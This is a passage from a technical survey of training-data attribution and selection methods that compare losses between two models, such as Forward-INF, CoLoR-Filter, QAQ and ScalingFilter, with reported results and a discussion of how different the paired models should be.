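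The neural-network result is also less general than it looks, because both influences follow the share of wrong labels. Training on a badly mislabelled group raises the loss on clean test images, and learning more clean images raises the loss on wrong labels. A high correlation therefore shows that both influences can detect mislabelling, but it is weak evidence that they would agree on which of two correctly labelled groups is more useful. On CIFAR-10, the correlation fell to 0.75 when only 20% of the training labels were wrong, and to 0.69 with a test set of 50 images.

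### Forward-INF

Forward-INF is the algorithm that Ko and colleagues built on the hypothesis:

1. Copy the trained model and update the copy on the test samples for a few steps.
2. Run the copy on every training example and record its loss.
3. Run the original model on every training example and record its loss.
4. Subtract the original model's loss from the copy's.

Only the test samples need gradients. Each training example needs two forward passes, and the original model's losses can be reused for other test samples. But every new test sample needs a new copy of the model and another pass over all the training data, so the method saves the most computation when there are few test samples and many training examples.

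By default, the updates use gradient ascent, which raises the copy's loss on the test samples. A well-trained model usually has small gradients on test data that resembles its training data, so ordinary training would barely change it. Ascent makes the copy unlearn the test samples, and the training examples whose loss rises most get the highest influence scores. Each score is the example's loss under the copy (the comparison model) minus its loss under the original (the reference model), which is the usual order. Ordinary training worked about equally well in the paper's experiments.

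Updating a copy of the model for a few steps also substitutes for retraining with the test data included. In the experiment with mislabelled groups, the substitute's correlation with the retrained version ranged from 0.91 to 0.995.

### What Forward-INF finds

In a test of data leakage, some test images were also in the training set, and each method had to rank the duplicate as the most influential training image. The table shows each rival method's results at its best setting on two photo datasets.

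| Method | CIFAR-10: duplicate ranked first | Minutes per test image | CIFAR-100: duplicate ranked first | Minutes per test image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-INF | 100% | 0.3 | 95% | 1.5 |
| Influence functions | 45% | 15 | 0% | 38 |
| TracIn | 6% | 36 | 10% | 215 |

In their introduction, Ko and colleagues give the competing methods' success rates on CIFAR-10 as 30% and 0%, which are lower than those methods' best results in the full comparison. The evaluation used only 20 test images because the competing methods were so slow.

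Duplicate detection also suits Forward-INF unusually well. Unlearning a test image raises the loss on that image, and the loss on its duplicate in the training set rises by exactly the same amount because the two images are identical. TracIn fails because other training images have larger gradients in a similar direction, so their dot products with the test image's gradient are larger than the duplicate's. Detecting a duplicate is therefore a good check that the procedure works, but it is weak evidence about the influence of examples that only resemble the test image.

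Ko and colleagues gave random labels to 20% of 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, then measured each image's influence on itself. The 300 images with the highest scores included more than 80% of the mislabelled ones. Finding as many with influence functions meant checking about 75% of all the images, which is little better than checking at random. A correctly labelled image has many similar images with the same label, so its loss changes less when the model unlearns it.

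One experiment tested how well Forward-INF and TracIn trace facts back to the training sentences that state them. The model was a fine-tuned version of mT5, a multilingual model from Google, and each method had the same limited time to search 15,000 candidates. Forward-INF's precision (the share of correct sentences among those it ranked highest) was 16.5%, against 13.7% for TracIn. Part of this lead comes from speed, since Forward-INF inspected about four times as many examples per minute. When the sentences were paraphrased, both methods had a precision of 15.5%.

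Even an accurate estimate of influence might not identify the sentence that states a fact. Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of GPT-2-type models, one with and one without the sentences that contain a certain fact or grammatical pattern, so they could verify which sentences had taught the model that fact or pattern. The examples that influence functions scored highest were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the fact or pattern itself. Sindlinger and colleagues didn't test Forward-INF, but it estimates the same quantity, so it probably has the same problem.

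Forward-INF also works on image generators. Ko and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on particular pictures, generated new images and searched up to 20,000 candidates for the picture responsible. The method ranked it first for all 20 objects they tried. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, see two weaknesses in this kind of method:

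- Plain gradient ascent has no natural stopping point and can ruin the whole model. They train on ordinary data at the same time and stop when the loss on the generated image is about as high as an untrained network's.
- A plain difference ignores how high the loss was to begin with. They divide the difference by the sum of the two losses, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 scores 0.33 and a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 scores only 0.09.

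The mirrored influence paper reports large improvements over existing methods on three image datasets, but notes that the reversed measurement correlates with influence without establishing a cause.

### UnTrac-Inv: tracing whole datasets

*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (Isonuma and Titov, 2024) applies the reversal to whole datasets. Its direct method, UnTrac, makes a model unlearn one training dataset at a time and measures how much the test loss rises. UnTrac-Inv makes the model unlearn the test set once and measures how much the loss rises on each training dataset. With eight training datasets, UnTrac-Inv takes one round of unlearning instead of eight.

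The experiment tested both methods on a language model with 125 million parameters, trained on equal amounts of eight collections, including news, books and Wikipedia. For comparison, it also included retraining the model without each collection in turn, which is practical for eight collections. The test sets contained toxic, biased or untruthful text because one purpose was to trace harmful output. The table gives each method's correlation with the retraining results.

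| Method | Toxic text | Biased text | Untruthful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnTrac | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| UnTrac-Inv | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Best gradient-based method | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The bottom row takes the best of five methods separately for each test set, so no single method did that well everywhere. UnTrac-Inv was less reliable when the collections had different sizes, with correlations of 0.39, 0.28 and 0.36. Eight collections are too few for a meaningful correlation, so Isonuma and Titov averaged over subsets of each test set. These figures are much lower than those for Ko and colleagues' mislabelled groups, probably because ordinary collections of text differ less than clean and mislabelled images do.

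The accuracy of UnTrac-Inv depends heavily on its settings. According to the derivation, it should work best with few steps and large batches, and it did fail with a batch of one example. With a batch of 256, its accuracy rose over the first few steps and then declined. A single step may have changed the losses too little to distinguish the collections, while after many steps the symmetry breaks down. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, also mattered. On the toxic text, the correlation was 0.38 with Adam, a common optimizer, but −0.10 with the plain gradient steps that the derivation assumes.

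### CoLoR-Filter: selecting from a web crawl

*CoLoR-Filter* (Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the reversal to choose training data. Using Bayes' rule as RHO-LOSS does, it scores each document by how much more probable the document becomes after a model learns the target data.

The comparison model has 150 million parameters and was trained on 3.1 billion tokens of C4. The reference model is a copy of it fine-tuned on the target data. A document's score is the gap between the two models' losses on it, which can also be read as a density ratio, as in the previous section. Both models stay fixed, so many machines can score documents in parallel before the main training starts. In an experiment that updated both models as the selection grew, training became unstable and the result was worse than random selection.

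In one experiment the target was books, represented by 25 million tokens. In another it was eight multiple-choice benchmarks, represented by 7.4 million tokens of their training questions with the correct answers. The table gives the average accuracy of 1.2-billion-parameter models on the eight benchmarks.

| Selection from C4 | Tokens used for training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 25 billion | 53.1 |
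| Best 1 in 7 | 25 billion | 56.5 |
| Best 1 in 16 | 10 billion | 57.6 |
| Best 1 in 32 | 5 billion | 55.8 |
| Best 1 in 64 | 2.5 billion | 54.6 |

The best 10 billion tokens gave a better model than the best 25 billion, so adding the lower-ranked 15 billion made the model worse. Selected data could match 25 billion random tokens with 11 times less data on the benchmarks and 25 times less on books. The savings in computation are smaller because scoring also takes computation. Keeping one document in 16 required 2.7 times less computation on the benchmarks and 5 times less on books, including the computation for the two small models.

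As in RHO-LOSS, both models were necessary. In a smaller experiment, where every model had 150 million parameters and trained on 3.1 billion tokens, selecting by the loss gap gave 49.1, random selection gave 46.3, and selecting by the reference model's loss alone gave 46.0.

The gains depend on the difference between the target and the pool. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues used C4 itself as the target, CoLoR-Filter did no better than random selection. The advantage on the benchmarks disappeared when they fine-tuned the finished 1.2-billion-parameter models on the target questions. The model trained on 2.6 billion selected tokens then scored 60.8, while the one trained on 25 billion random tokens scored 61.6. The first model still needed about a tenth of the data, but a developer could also get much of its accuracy gain by training on the target questions directly. On books, the selected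 data kept its lead after fine-tuning, with a loss of 2.96 against 3.07.

### Warm-up data and target-aligned paths

For fine-tuning, Jain and colleagues first train a model on a small random part of the pool (the warm-up). They then train it briefly on 1,024 target examples and score each remaining example in the pool by how much its loss changes. They tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three collections of instructions. In four of five experiments, training on data chosen this way gave a lower test loss than training on data chosen by LESS, a method that compares gradients. The exception was one of the two experiments where the pool contained no data from the target collection.

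Warm-up is necessary because an example's influence depends on what the model already knows. To measure how much the choice of warm-up data matters, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) ran LESS six times with different warm-up data in *Let the Target Select for Itself*, keeping the pool, target data and scoring rule the same. They then compared the 500 highest-scoring examples from each pair of runs. The median overlap was 42%, and for one pair it was only 7%. The finished models scored between 57.4 and 62.6 on the multilingual benchmark TyDiQA. Training on the whole pool gave 62.3, so with some warm-ups, selecting data gave clearly worse results than using all of it.

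These runs used a gradient-based method, but the problem also applies to loss gaps, because a gap depends on the two models that produce it. Yang and colleagues therefore leave the pool out of the warm-up. Their method, TACS (Target-Aligned Candidate Selection), trains the base model only on a small sample of target data and saves two versions, one after the first pass through the sample and one at the end. The score is the loss gap between them divided by the earlier version's loss:

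score = (loss after first pass − loss at end) / loss after first pass

The method starts from the first pass because the earliest changes may mostly reflect formatting. Training changes only a small number of the model's parameters, to keep it from memorising the sample. The tests used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and four pools of instructions. The table gives averages over the pools for TyDiQA, MMLU and BBH (a set of reasoning tasks).

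| Task | Before fine-tuning | Whole pool | Random | LESS | Jain and colleagues' method | TACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDiQA | 42.00 | 51.97 | 48.07 | 59.69 | 57.45 | 60.89 |
| MMLU | 56.22 | 54.42 | 55.72 | 55.69 | 54.93 | 56.08 |
| BBH | 48.61 | 47.34 | 47.40 | 47.55 | 47.86 | 47.85 |

Selection helped a lot on TyDiQA, where TACS beat LESS by 1.2 points. On the other two tasks, every method's average score was lower than the model's score before fine-tuning, and the methods differed only slightly in how much they lowered it.

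TACS does not depend on warm-up data, but it depends more on the target sample, which determines both the models and the direction of the scores. For TyDiQA, the sample had only nine examples. The best training length also varied by task, and Yang and colleagues choose it by checking whether what the model learns from one part of the sample carries over to the rest.

TACS needed 58 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to select data from four pools for three targets, compared with 125 for Jain and colleagues' method and 187 for LESS. This advantage shrinks as targets are added because TACS, like Forward-INF, needs a new updated model and another pass over the pool for every target, while LESS can store the pool's gradients and reuse them. By Yang and colleagues' formulas for compute, LESS needs less compute than TACS for a single pool with seven or more targets.

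## Do weak and strong models disagree usefully about fine-tuning examples?

Weak and strong models rank fine-tuning examples in broadly the same order, but they often disagree about the top few. Some researchers rely on the agreement and use a small model to choose data for a large one, while others score examples by the disagreement.

A fine-tuning example has a question (or instruction) and an answer. Training teaches the model to produce the answer, so researchers usually measure the loss on the answer given the question. They can also compare that loss with the loss on the answer alone, or measure how well the answer predicts the question. Scores from the two directions rank the same examples quite differently, so the direction matters when comparing results.

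### A small model choosing for a large one

Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) compares the answer with and without its question:

IFD = perplexity of the answer given the question / perplexity of the answer alone

The logarithm of IFD is a difference between two losses, but both come from one model. If an answer has a perplexity of 12 alone and 6 after the question, its IFD is 0.5, so the question makes the answer much easier to predict. An IFD just below 1 means the question hardly helps, which the method treats as a sign that the example is difficult and useful. An IFD above 1 means the question makes the answer harder to predict, so the method discards the example.

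*Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) computed IFD with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on three instruction collections. Alpaca, the oldest, contains 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. The table shows how closely GPT-2's ranking matches Llama 2's.

| Collection | Rank correlation | Shared among the top 5% | Shared among the top 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
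| Alpaca | 0.68 | 28% | 49% |
| Alpaca with GPT-4 answers | 0.79 | 24% | 51% |
| WizardLM | 0.80 | 42% | 61% |

Random selection would give overlaps of 5% and 15%, so the two models agree more than chance would predict. But a developer who keeps only the top 5% of Alpaca gets mostly different examples depending on which model scores them.

They then fine-tuned Llama 2 on the selected examples and used GPT-4 to compare the quality of the resulting model's answers with those of a model trained on all of Alpaca. A score of 1 means as many wins as losses, and 1.1 means that wins exceed losses by 10% of the number of comparisons.

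| Selection from Alpaca | 5% kept | 10% kept | 15% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2's perplexity | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2's IFD | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.19 |
| Llama 2's IFD | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.29 |

Training on examples selected with GPT-2's scores beat training on the full dataset, but Llama 2 did better still when trained on examples selected with its own scores. Scoring the data took 8 minutes with GPT-2 and 161 with Llama 2. Li and colleagues present this as a worthwhile tradeoff, which is reasonable if scoring time is the constraint. But on the collection with GPT-4 answers, training on the top 5% by GPT-2's scores barely beat training on all the data, at 1.01.

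### Learning percentage

Mekala, Nguyen and Shang (2024), in *Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data*, compare a model before and after its first pass through the data. Write P0 for an example's perplexity before training, P1 for its perplexity after the first pass and Pn for its perplexity at the end:

learning percentage = (P0 − P1) / (P0 − Pn)

A high value means the model learned the example early, so it was easy. The method clusters the examples by topic and keeps those with the lowest learning percentage in each cluster. A faster variant divides by P0 instead, so training can stop after one pass. This score equals 1 − P1/P0, and P0/P1 is the exponential of the loss gap between the two versions of the model. The score therefore ranks examples in the same order as the loss gap, but this method keeps the smallest gaps, whereas CoLoR-Filter keeps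 the largest.

The reversal makes some sense because the later version has trained on the examples it scores. A small gap can then mean that one pass wasn't enough to learn the example, or that the example is noise. Mekala and colleagues read 250 of the lowest-scoring examples and found six bad ones (2.4%), while people who cleaned the whole of Alpaca had removed 0.47% of it.

Mekala and colleagues tested whether small models could choose training examples for large ones, using OPT, a family of models from Meta. They compared the models' rankings of the examples by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On Alpaca, tau with the 13-billion-parameter model's ranking rose from 0.52 for a 350-million-parameter model to 0.69 for a 6.7-billion-parameter one. A tau of 0.52 means that two models put about 76% of all pairs of examples in the same order. When the largest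 model trained on the smallest one's choices, its average win rate was only 1.4 points lower than when it trained on its own. As with IFD, the models' choices overlapped less when a smaller share of the data was kept. For strict selection, they recommend a scoring model of at least 2.7 billion parameters.

The selected examples also had long answers, which may explain part of the benefit. Answers in the lowest-scoring 1% of Alpaca averaged 547 characters, about twice the overall average of 270. In a later experiment on 10,000 Alpaca examples, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *InstructDiff* that keeping only the 10% with the longest answers raised a Llama 3 model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, from 8.2% to 11.0%. Their two-model method reached 12.1%. These win rates are adjusted for the judge's preference for longer answers.

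### QAQ

Lei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *QAQ*, score code examples in the opposite direction. Their reverse mutual information (RMI) measures how much the answer helps a model predict the question:

RMI = loss on the question alone − loss on the question given the answer

They argue that very high and very low RMI are both bad. One question in their data asked how to convert a "gritty sulla matrix", a meaningless phrase that the answer repeated. Conditioning on the answer cut the question's perplexity by a factor of 29, giving an RMI of 3.37. Another question was just "Hi!", followed by an incoherent offer of help with Python, and its RMI was −0.13.

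A question that is easy to predict has little loss to remove, so a raw ranking would penalise simple questions. The method therefore sorts the examples into ten groups by the question's perplexity and ranks RMI within each group, from 0 to 1. It does this with two models and subtracts:

score = strong model's rank − weak model's rank

Each RMI is a difference between two losses, so the score compares two differences. It is high when the answer helps the strong model predict the question but does little to help the weak one. Lei and colleagues take this as a sign that the example is valid and still worth learning. When an example ranks high for both models, they suspect repetition, which even a weak model can detect.

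The strong model, DeepSeek-Coder with 6.7 billion parameters, was also the model that was fine-tuned. The weak model was Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters. The pool contained about 310,000 machine-written code examples, and each selection in the table keeps 25% of them. The figures are the percentages of programming problems solved on two benchmarks.

| Selection | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
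| All data | 78.1 | 71.7 |
| Random | 73.8 | 68.5 |
| IFD | 72.0 | 64.8 |
| Strong model's RMI, 50th to 75th percentile | 77.4 | 71.4 |
| Strong rank far above weak rank (QAQ) | 77.4 | 71.4 |
| Weak rank far above strong rank | 71.3 | 74.9 |
| Both ranks high | 74.4 | 71.2 |
| Both ranks low | 71.3 | 66.1 |

QAQ nearly matches training on the full data while using a quarter of it. In a second test, on mathematics, it scored 91.6 on a set of competition problems, compared with 90.6 for all the data and 87.8 for a random quarter. These results are useful, but the table gives little support to the explanation, because a middle band of the strong model's own scores did exactly as well as the two-model score. Lei and colleagues prefer the disagreement score because the user doesn't have to choose a band.

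The reversed score is a bigger problem. By Lei and colleagues' reasoning, examples that the weak model ranks much higher than the strong model does should be too easy to be worth keeping, yet selecting them gave the best MBPP result, better even than the full data. When they replaced the weak model with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model that is better at code than DeepSeek-Coder, the results matched or improved on the original pairing. They conclude that the two models need to disagree meaningfully, whichever is stronger. But all the results come from single runs, with the best checkpoint chosen for the code tests, and HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a three-point lead is about five problems.

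### Whether the findings conflict

Superfiltering and QAQ measure different things. Lei and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.25 between RMI and IFD on the same examples, so agreement between models on one score is weak evidence that they agree on the other.

Superfiltering and QAQ also report nearly the same agreement between weak and strong models. The two models' RMI rankings had a correlation of about 0.7 and shared 76% of their top halves, while the correlation for IFD on Alpaca was 0.68. Superfiltering treats a correlation of this size as high enough to replace the large model, while QAQ looks for information in the remaining disagreement.

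Both experiments suggest that the examples on which the two models disagree matter in training. Llama 2 learned more from examples selected by its own IFD scores than from those selected by GPT-2's. Lei and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder on the half of the data with the highest RMI. It solved 78.1% of HumanEval when its own ranking selected that half and 72.6% when the small Qwen model's ranking did, although the two halves shared three quarters of their examples.

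A weak model can therefore probably filter out bad examples for a strong one, because a mismatched or garbled answer is bad for any model. It is less reliable for picking the most useful few per cent, because those depend on what the strong model already knows.

Even the agreement between weak and strong models may matter less with a larger pool. Superfiltering and the learning percentage chose from at most 52,000 examples. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that, with pools of up to 5.8 million examples, many recently proposed methods did worse than random selection and used more computation, and some got worse as the pool grew.

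### Sampling by a difference in entropy

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-Driven Learning*, use a model's own past as the weak model. They fine-tune a base model in the ordinary way, call the result the strong model and keep the base model as the weak one. They then measure each model's entropy (its uncertainty about the next token) on every training example, averaged over the answer's tokens. Writing S for the strong model's entropy and W for the weak model's, the chance of drawing an example for further training is proportional to

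α × max(0, W − S) + β × S + γ × max(0, S − W)

The α term favours examples on which fine-tuning reduced the uncertainty, so that the model consolidates them. The β term favours examples that the strong model still finds difficult, and the γ term favours those on which it has become less certain. The method samples as many examples as the dataset contains, with replacement, then removes duplicates.

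The default values are α = 0.1, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1. Because α and γ are equal, the formula simplifies to 0.8 × S + 0.1 × |S − W|, so the direction of the disagreement doesn't affect the score. The size of the disagreement has little effect either. On a sample of 200 training examples, the average entropy was 0.52 for the weak model (W) and 0.44 for the strong one (S). At those values, the difference contributes 0.008 to a total of 0.36, so the selector mostly samples by the strong model's own uncertainty.

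The selector is one of the method's two parts. The other, which Chen and colleagues call joint training, mixes the two models' predictions during training, so that wrong answers that the weak model rates as likely are corrected more strongly. The table shows each part's effect on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
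| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.4 |
| With the selector | 56.3 |
| With joint training | 58.2 |
| With both | 59.9 |

The selector adds just under two points in either case and cuts joint training from 218 steps to 123. But sampling by the strong model's entropy alone (β = 1) scored 68.3 on a 500-problem benchmark, against 68.2 for the default. The default scored higher on AIME 2025, 16.7 against 9.7, but that is a lead of only about two problems out of 30.

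Su and colleagues reach nearly the opposite rule about entropy. They fine-tune a copy of the base model on a random tenth of the pool and discard the examples with the largest and smallest loss gaps between the base model and the copy. From the rest, they keep those whose entropy fell least, or rose most. On 10,000 mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 31.6 over five benchmarks after training on the selected tenth and 27.1 after training on everything. Selecting by entropy under one model gave 29.8 for the lowest-entropy examples and 21.6 for the highest-entropy ones, which the weak-driven selector mainly favours.

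The stage of training may explain this. Su and colleagues choose the only fine-tuning data that a base model will get, while Chen and colleagues choose extra training examples for a model that has already trained on the whole set. High entropy may point to confusing examples early in training and to examples the model has not finished learning later.

### Preference pairs that help one model and harm another

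Each example in preference data is a question with two answers, one of which an annotator preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that an example's value depends on the model, so the same example may benefit one model and harm another.

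They used gradients to estimate the influence of 5,000 pairs, then continued training two small models on the lowest, middle or highest third. The lowest third raised the loss on new pairs, and the highest third lowered it at first but then led to overfitting. Only the middle third gave steady improvement. They attribute this to people disagreeing about preferences, which means a validation set reflects only roughly what people want.

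Estimating influence with gradients took ten hours for a model of about a billion parameters, so a loss gap was used instead. The comparison model is the model in training, and the reference model is a copy trained further on validation pairs. Pairs are kept if they fall in the middle range of both this gap and a second score, which measures how strongly the model already favours the preferred answer. Computing both scores took five minutes.

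The table shows how often a judge preferred each model's answers on AlpacaEval to the answers the same model gave before preference training. Each selection keeps 64% of the pairs.

| Model | All pairs | Random | GPT-4's ratings | Separate reward model | Loss gap and second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 78.4 | 75.9 | 81.1 | 83.8 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 63.9 | 64.1 | 63.8 | 69.4 | 71.5 |

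Selecting pairs by GPT-4's ratings helped Llama but not Qwen. On a smaller benchmark of 80 questions, the same selection raised Llama's win rate from 73.8 to 80.3 and lowered Qwen's from 62.1 to 52.2. Selections by the reward model, a separate model that scores answers, helped both, so some of a pair's value carries over from one model to the other. These results are for whole selections, so they are only indirect evidence about any single pair.

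Zhang and colleagues also compared the pairs selected for different models and found more overlap within the Pythia family than between families. That may explain why the learning-percentage experiments, which used small and large models of the same family, went so well. With Llama 2, the 13-billion-parameter model did four points better on the tenth of Alpaca selected using the 7-billion-parameter model than on the tenth selected using the 13-billion-parameter model itself. Superfiltering paired GPT-2 with Llama 2 and found that the large model did better on data selected using the large model. The two experiments used different scores, so they are only loosely comparable, but a small model from the same family looks like the safer substitute.

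## How different must the two models be?

The two models must differ enough in ability for their loss gaps to stand out from chance differences between training runs. They should differ in little else, because every difference between them can affect the gap. The stronger model must be able to learn the text, and roughly the same text should be difficult for the pair as for the model that will train on the selected data. For language models, researchers have directly tested little beyond the effects of the pair's sizes and training data.

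### Pairs of similar size

ScalingFilter keeps the documents that a larger GPT-2 model predicts much better than a smaller one does. Li and colleagues tested how much the sizes matter by repeating the selection with three pairs of models and training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each resulting dataset. The table also gives the average loss gap that the original Chinchilla scaling law predicts for each pair.

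| Smaller model | Larger model | Predicted average gap | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 774 million | 0.33 | 51.27 |
| 124 million | 335 million | 0.21 | 50.31 |
| 335 million | 774 million | 0.13 | 49.99 |

Accuracy falls as the predicted gap shrinks. The perplexity filter scored 50.15 with the 774-million-parameter model alone, so adding a 335-million-parameter model did not help. Randomly selected text scored 48.18, so even the closest pair removed some bad documents.

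The pair of models closest in size scored lower than the pair furthest apart on all seven tasks, and the remaining pair scored lower on six. But the average scores differ by only 0.96 and 1.28 points, and the paper reports no repeat runs. Doubling the batch size (the number of text sequences per training update) alone lowered ScalingFilter's score by 1.15 points. Li and colleagues suggest that a larger difference in size makes the models differ more in how well they fit a text, and they leave a proper test to future work.

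Experiments on generating text also suggest that the two models should differ substantially in size. Contrastive decoding chooses each token by subtracting the log-probabilities of a small "amateur" model from those of a large "expert" model, much as a loss gap does for existing text. In *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), using the same model in both roles produced highly repetitive text, and pairing the largest expert with the smallest amateur worked best. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) used a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters as the expert on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. An amateur with 1.5 billion parameters improved the results, but one with 7 billion worsened them.

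The 65- and 7-billion-parameter models differ in size by a factor of nine, while the best GPT-2 pair differs by only a factor of six. A size ratio that is large enough for one purpose can therefore be too small for another.

### Signal and noise

Close pairs probably do badly because of noise. If a developer trains the same model twice, with different random starting parameters and a different data order, the two copies have slightly different losses on any given document. A measured loss gap includes these chance differences.

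Call a document's true gap the average over many training runs of both models. If the true gaps have a standard deviation of s across documents, and chance adds independent noise with a standard deviation of n, then

correlation between measured and true gap = s / √(s² + n²)

As two models become more alike, their true gaps shrink towards zero on every document, so s shrinks too. The noise stays about the same, because each model still has its own chance errors. The numbers below are illustrative, not measured. The last column gives the share of documents in the top half by measured gap that are also in the top half by true gap, assuming that gaps and noise follow a bell curve. A random choice would give 50%.

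| Spread of true gaps (s) | Noise (n) | Correlation | Correctly placed in the top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 90% |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 67% |
| 0.03 | 0.025 | 0.77 | 78% |

Noise hardly matters with a wide pair, but with a close pair, a third of the selected half doesn't belong there. One remedy, shown in the last row, is to train four copies of each model and average their losses, which halves the noise. Methods that compare more models, such as PreSelect (six) and perplexity correlations (ninety), should get some of the same benefit.

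Nobody seems to have measured n for single documents, so 0.05 is a guess. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five copies of a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens, and their average losses had a standard deviation of 0.008. Varying only the starting parameters gave 0.0076, and varying only the data order gave 0.0072, so either source of randomness alone produces most of the variation.

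These figures describe the average loss over many documents. Chance errors on single documents partly cancel in an average, so n is probably larger. But some of the variation may raise or lower the loss on every document equally, which wouldn't change the ranking, so n could also be smaller.

*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) followed the loss on single examples through five training runs. In the median case, an example's curve in one run was closer to its own curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other examples. Noise this small rarely confuses the losses of two examples, but it can still put their loss gaps in the wrong order, because gaps differ much less between examples than losses do. In the invented example at the start, the cookie notice and the textbook passage differed by 2.05 in the larger model's loss but by only 0.55 in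 the gap.

In the same experiment, some examples fairly consistently varied more between runs than others. Estimates of an example's variability from different sets of three runs had a correlation of 0.80, though overlap between the sets raises this figure somewhat. If loss gaps behave similarly, the documents with the most variable scores will appear too often at both ends of the ranking. This would harm a filter that keeps only the top few per cent more than one that keeps 70%.

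*PolyPythias* (2025) already provides the models needed for a direct measurement, in five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained with ten random seeds. Someone could compute a document's loss under all fifty models, use the average gap between two sizes to estimate the true gap, and estimate n from the variation among the ten seeds.

### Differences other than ability

In a filter based on model size, both models should be trained on the same data. Li and colleagues tested whether the choice of data matters. They trained new pairs of models on Wikipedia, OpenWebText or unfiltered Common Crawl, using at most 25 billion tokens each, and compared them with OpenAI's original GPT-2 pair, which was trained on WebText. The table gives the accuracy of the models trained on each selection. For the classifier and importance resampling, the named collection is the sample of good text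 that the method imitates.

| Collection | ScalingFilter | Classifier | Importance resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebText | 51.27 | – | – |
| Wikipedia | 51.12 | 50.14 | 48.18 |
| OpenWebText | 50.49 | 50.65 | 50.54 |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl | 50.30 | – | – |

All four model pairs beat random text by more than two points, so the method doesn't depend on OpenAI's models. Importance resampling depends much more on its sample, since it did no better than random text when that sample was Wikipedia. The classifier was about as stable as ScalingFilter and did slightly better when both used OpenWebText.

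OpenWebText is an imitation of WebText, yet the two pairs are 0.78 points apart. This gap may come from differences in how well the pairs were trained, or from chance. Either way, it is nearly as large as the 0.96 points between two of the pairs in the size test, so the size result is less certain.

The pair trained on unfiltered Common Crawl did worst. It may have learned the patterns of spam and broken pages, which a larger model learns better too. It may also have trained on some of the pages it later scored. Marion and colleagues found something similar when they filtered by the loss of a single model. When they kept the middle or top of the ranking, a model trained on Wikipedia gave consistently better results than one trained on Common Crawl.

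In all of these pairs, the two models shared their training data. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of what happens when they don't. It used more than 6,000 checkpoints to study how a model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on another. Models of different sizes and designs fell on nearly the same curve if they were trained on the same data, and on a different curve if they weren't.

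In their experiments, a 417-million-parameter Llama model trained on about 8 billion tokens from part of the Pile had a loss of 2.75 on that kind of text. A model with the same design and size, trained on C4, had a loss of 4.05. The gap of 1.30 comes entirely from the training data, and it is about four times the gap of 0.33 that the scaling law predicts for the best GPT-2 pair. Replacing Llama with Mamba, a quite different design, changed the C4 model's loss on the Pile text by only 0.08. These are averages over whole collections, so they don't show how much the ranking of individual documents would change. But if a small model has learned from C4 and a large one from the Pile, a high gap will probably reflect the Pile training more than the difference in size.

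When the gap is meant to reflect a particular kind of text, the two models should instead differ in training data and match in size. Rho-1 gained little when a small reference model selected tokens for a much larger one.

Pang and colleagues point out that the two models can have different designs as long as they share a tokenizer. A shared tokenizer is necessary when the method scores single tokens, but for whole documents, measuring loss per byte is enough. If one model splits a page into 900 tokens with an average loss of 3.0 and another splits it into 1,200 with an average of 2.25, the average losses per token differ by 0.75, but the total loss is 2,700 for both, so the loss per byte is the same. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared models by loss per byte and found that the choice of tokenizer then made only a minor difference.

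Lei and colleagues' code experiments seem to contradict the idea that the two models must differ in ability. In one, they replaced their 0.6-billion-parameter weak model with a general-purpose Mistral model of 7 billion parameters, slightly larger than the "strong" model. The model trained on the data this pair selected scored 75.0 on HumanEval and 74.6 on MBPP, compared with 77.4 and 71.4 for the original pair.

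The signal-to-noise argument can also cover two models from different families. They can disagree strongly even if neither is more able overall, so the spread s is large. But it is much harder to know what the disagreement measures. DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral differ in training data, tokenizer and design, and the score could reflect any of these.

Another thing to avoid is scoring text with a model that trained on it. Wang and colleagues use a reference model to estimate how much of the difference in loss between two datasets comes from one being less predictable. They require that the reference model has not trained on the training data of the model under study, because its low loss would then make that data look more predictable than it is.

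### Text that is too hard for both models

If neither model can predict a text, the gap is small, just as it is for a random string. Suppose a page of advanced mathematics has a loss of 5.1 under a 124-million-parameter model and 5.0 under a 774-million-parameter one. The gap is 0.1, which ranks the page near the random string, whose gap is 0.05. Replacing the larger model with a 70-billion-parameter one that has a loss of 3.2 on the page would raise the gap to 1.9 and move the page close to the top of the ranking.

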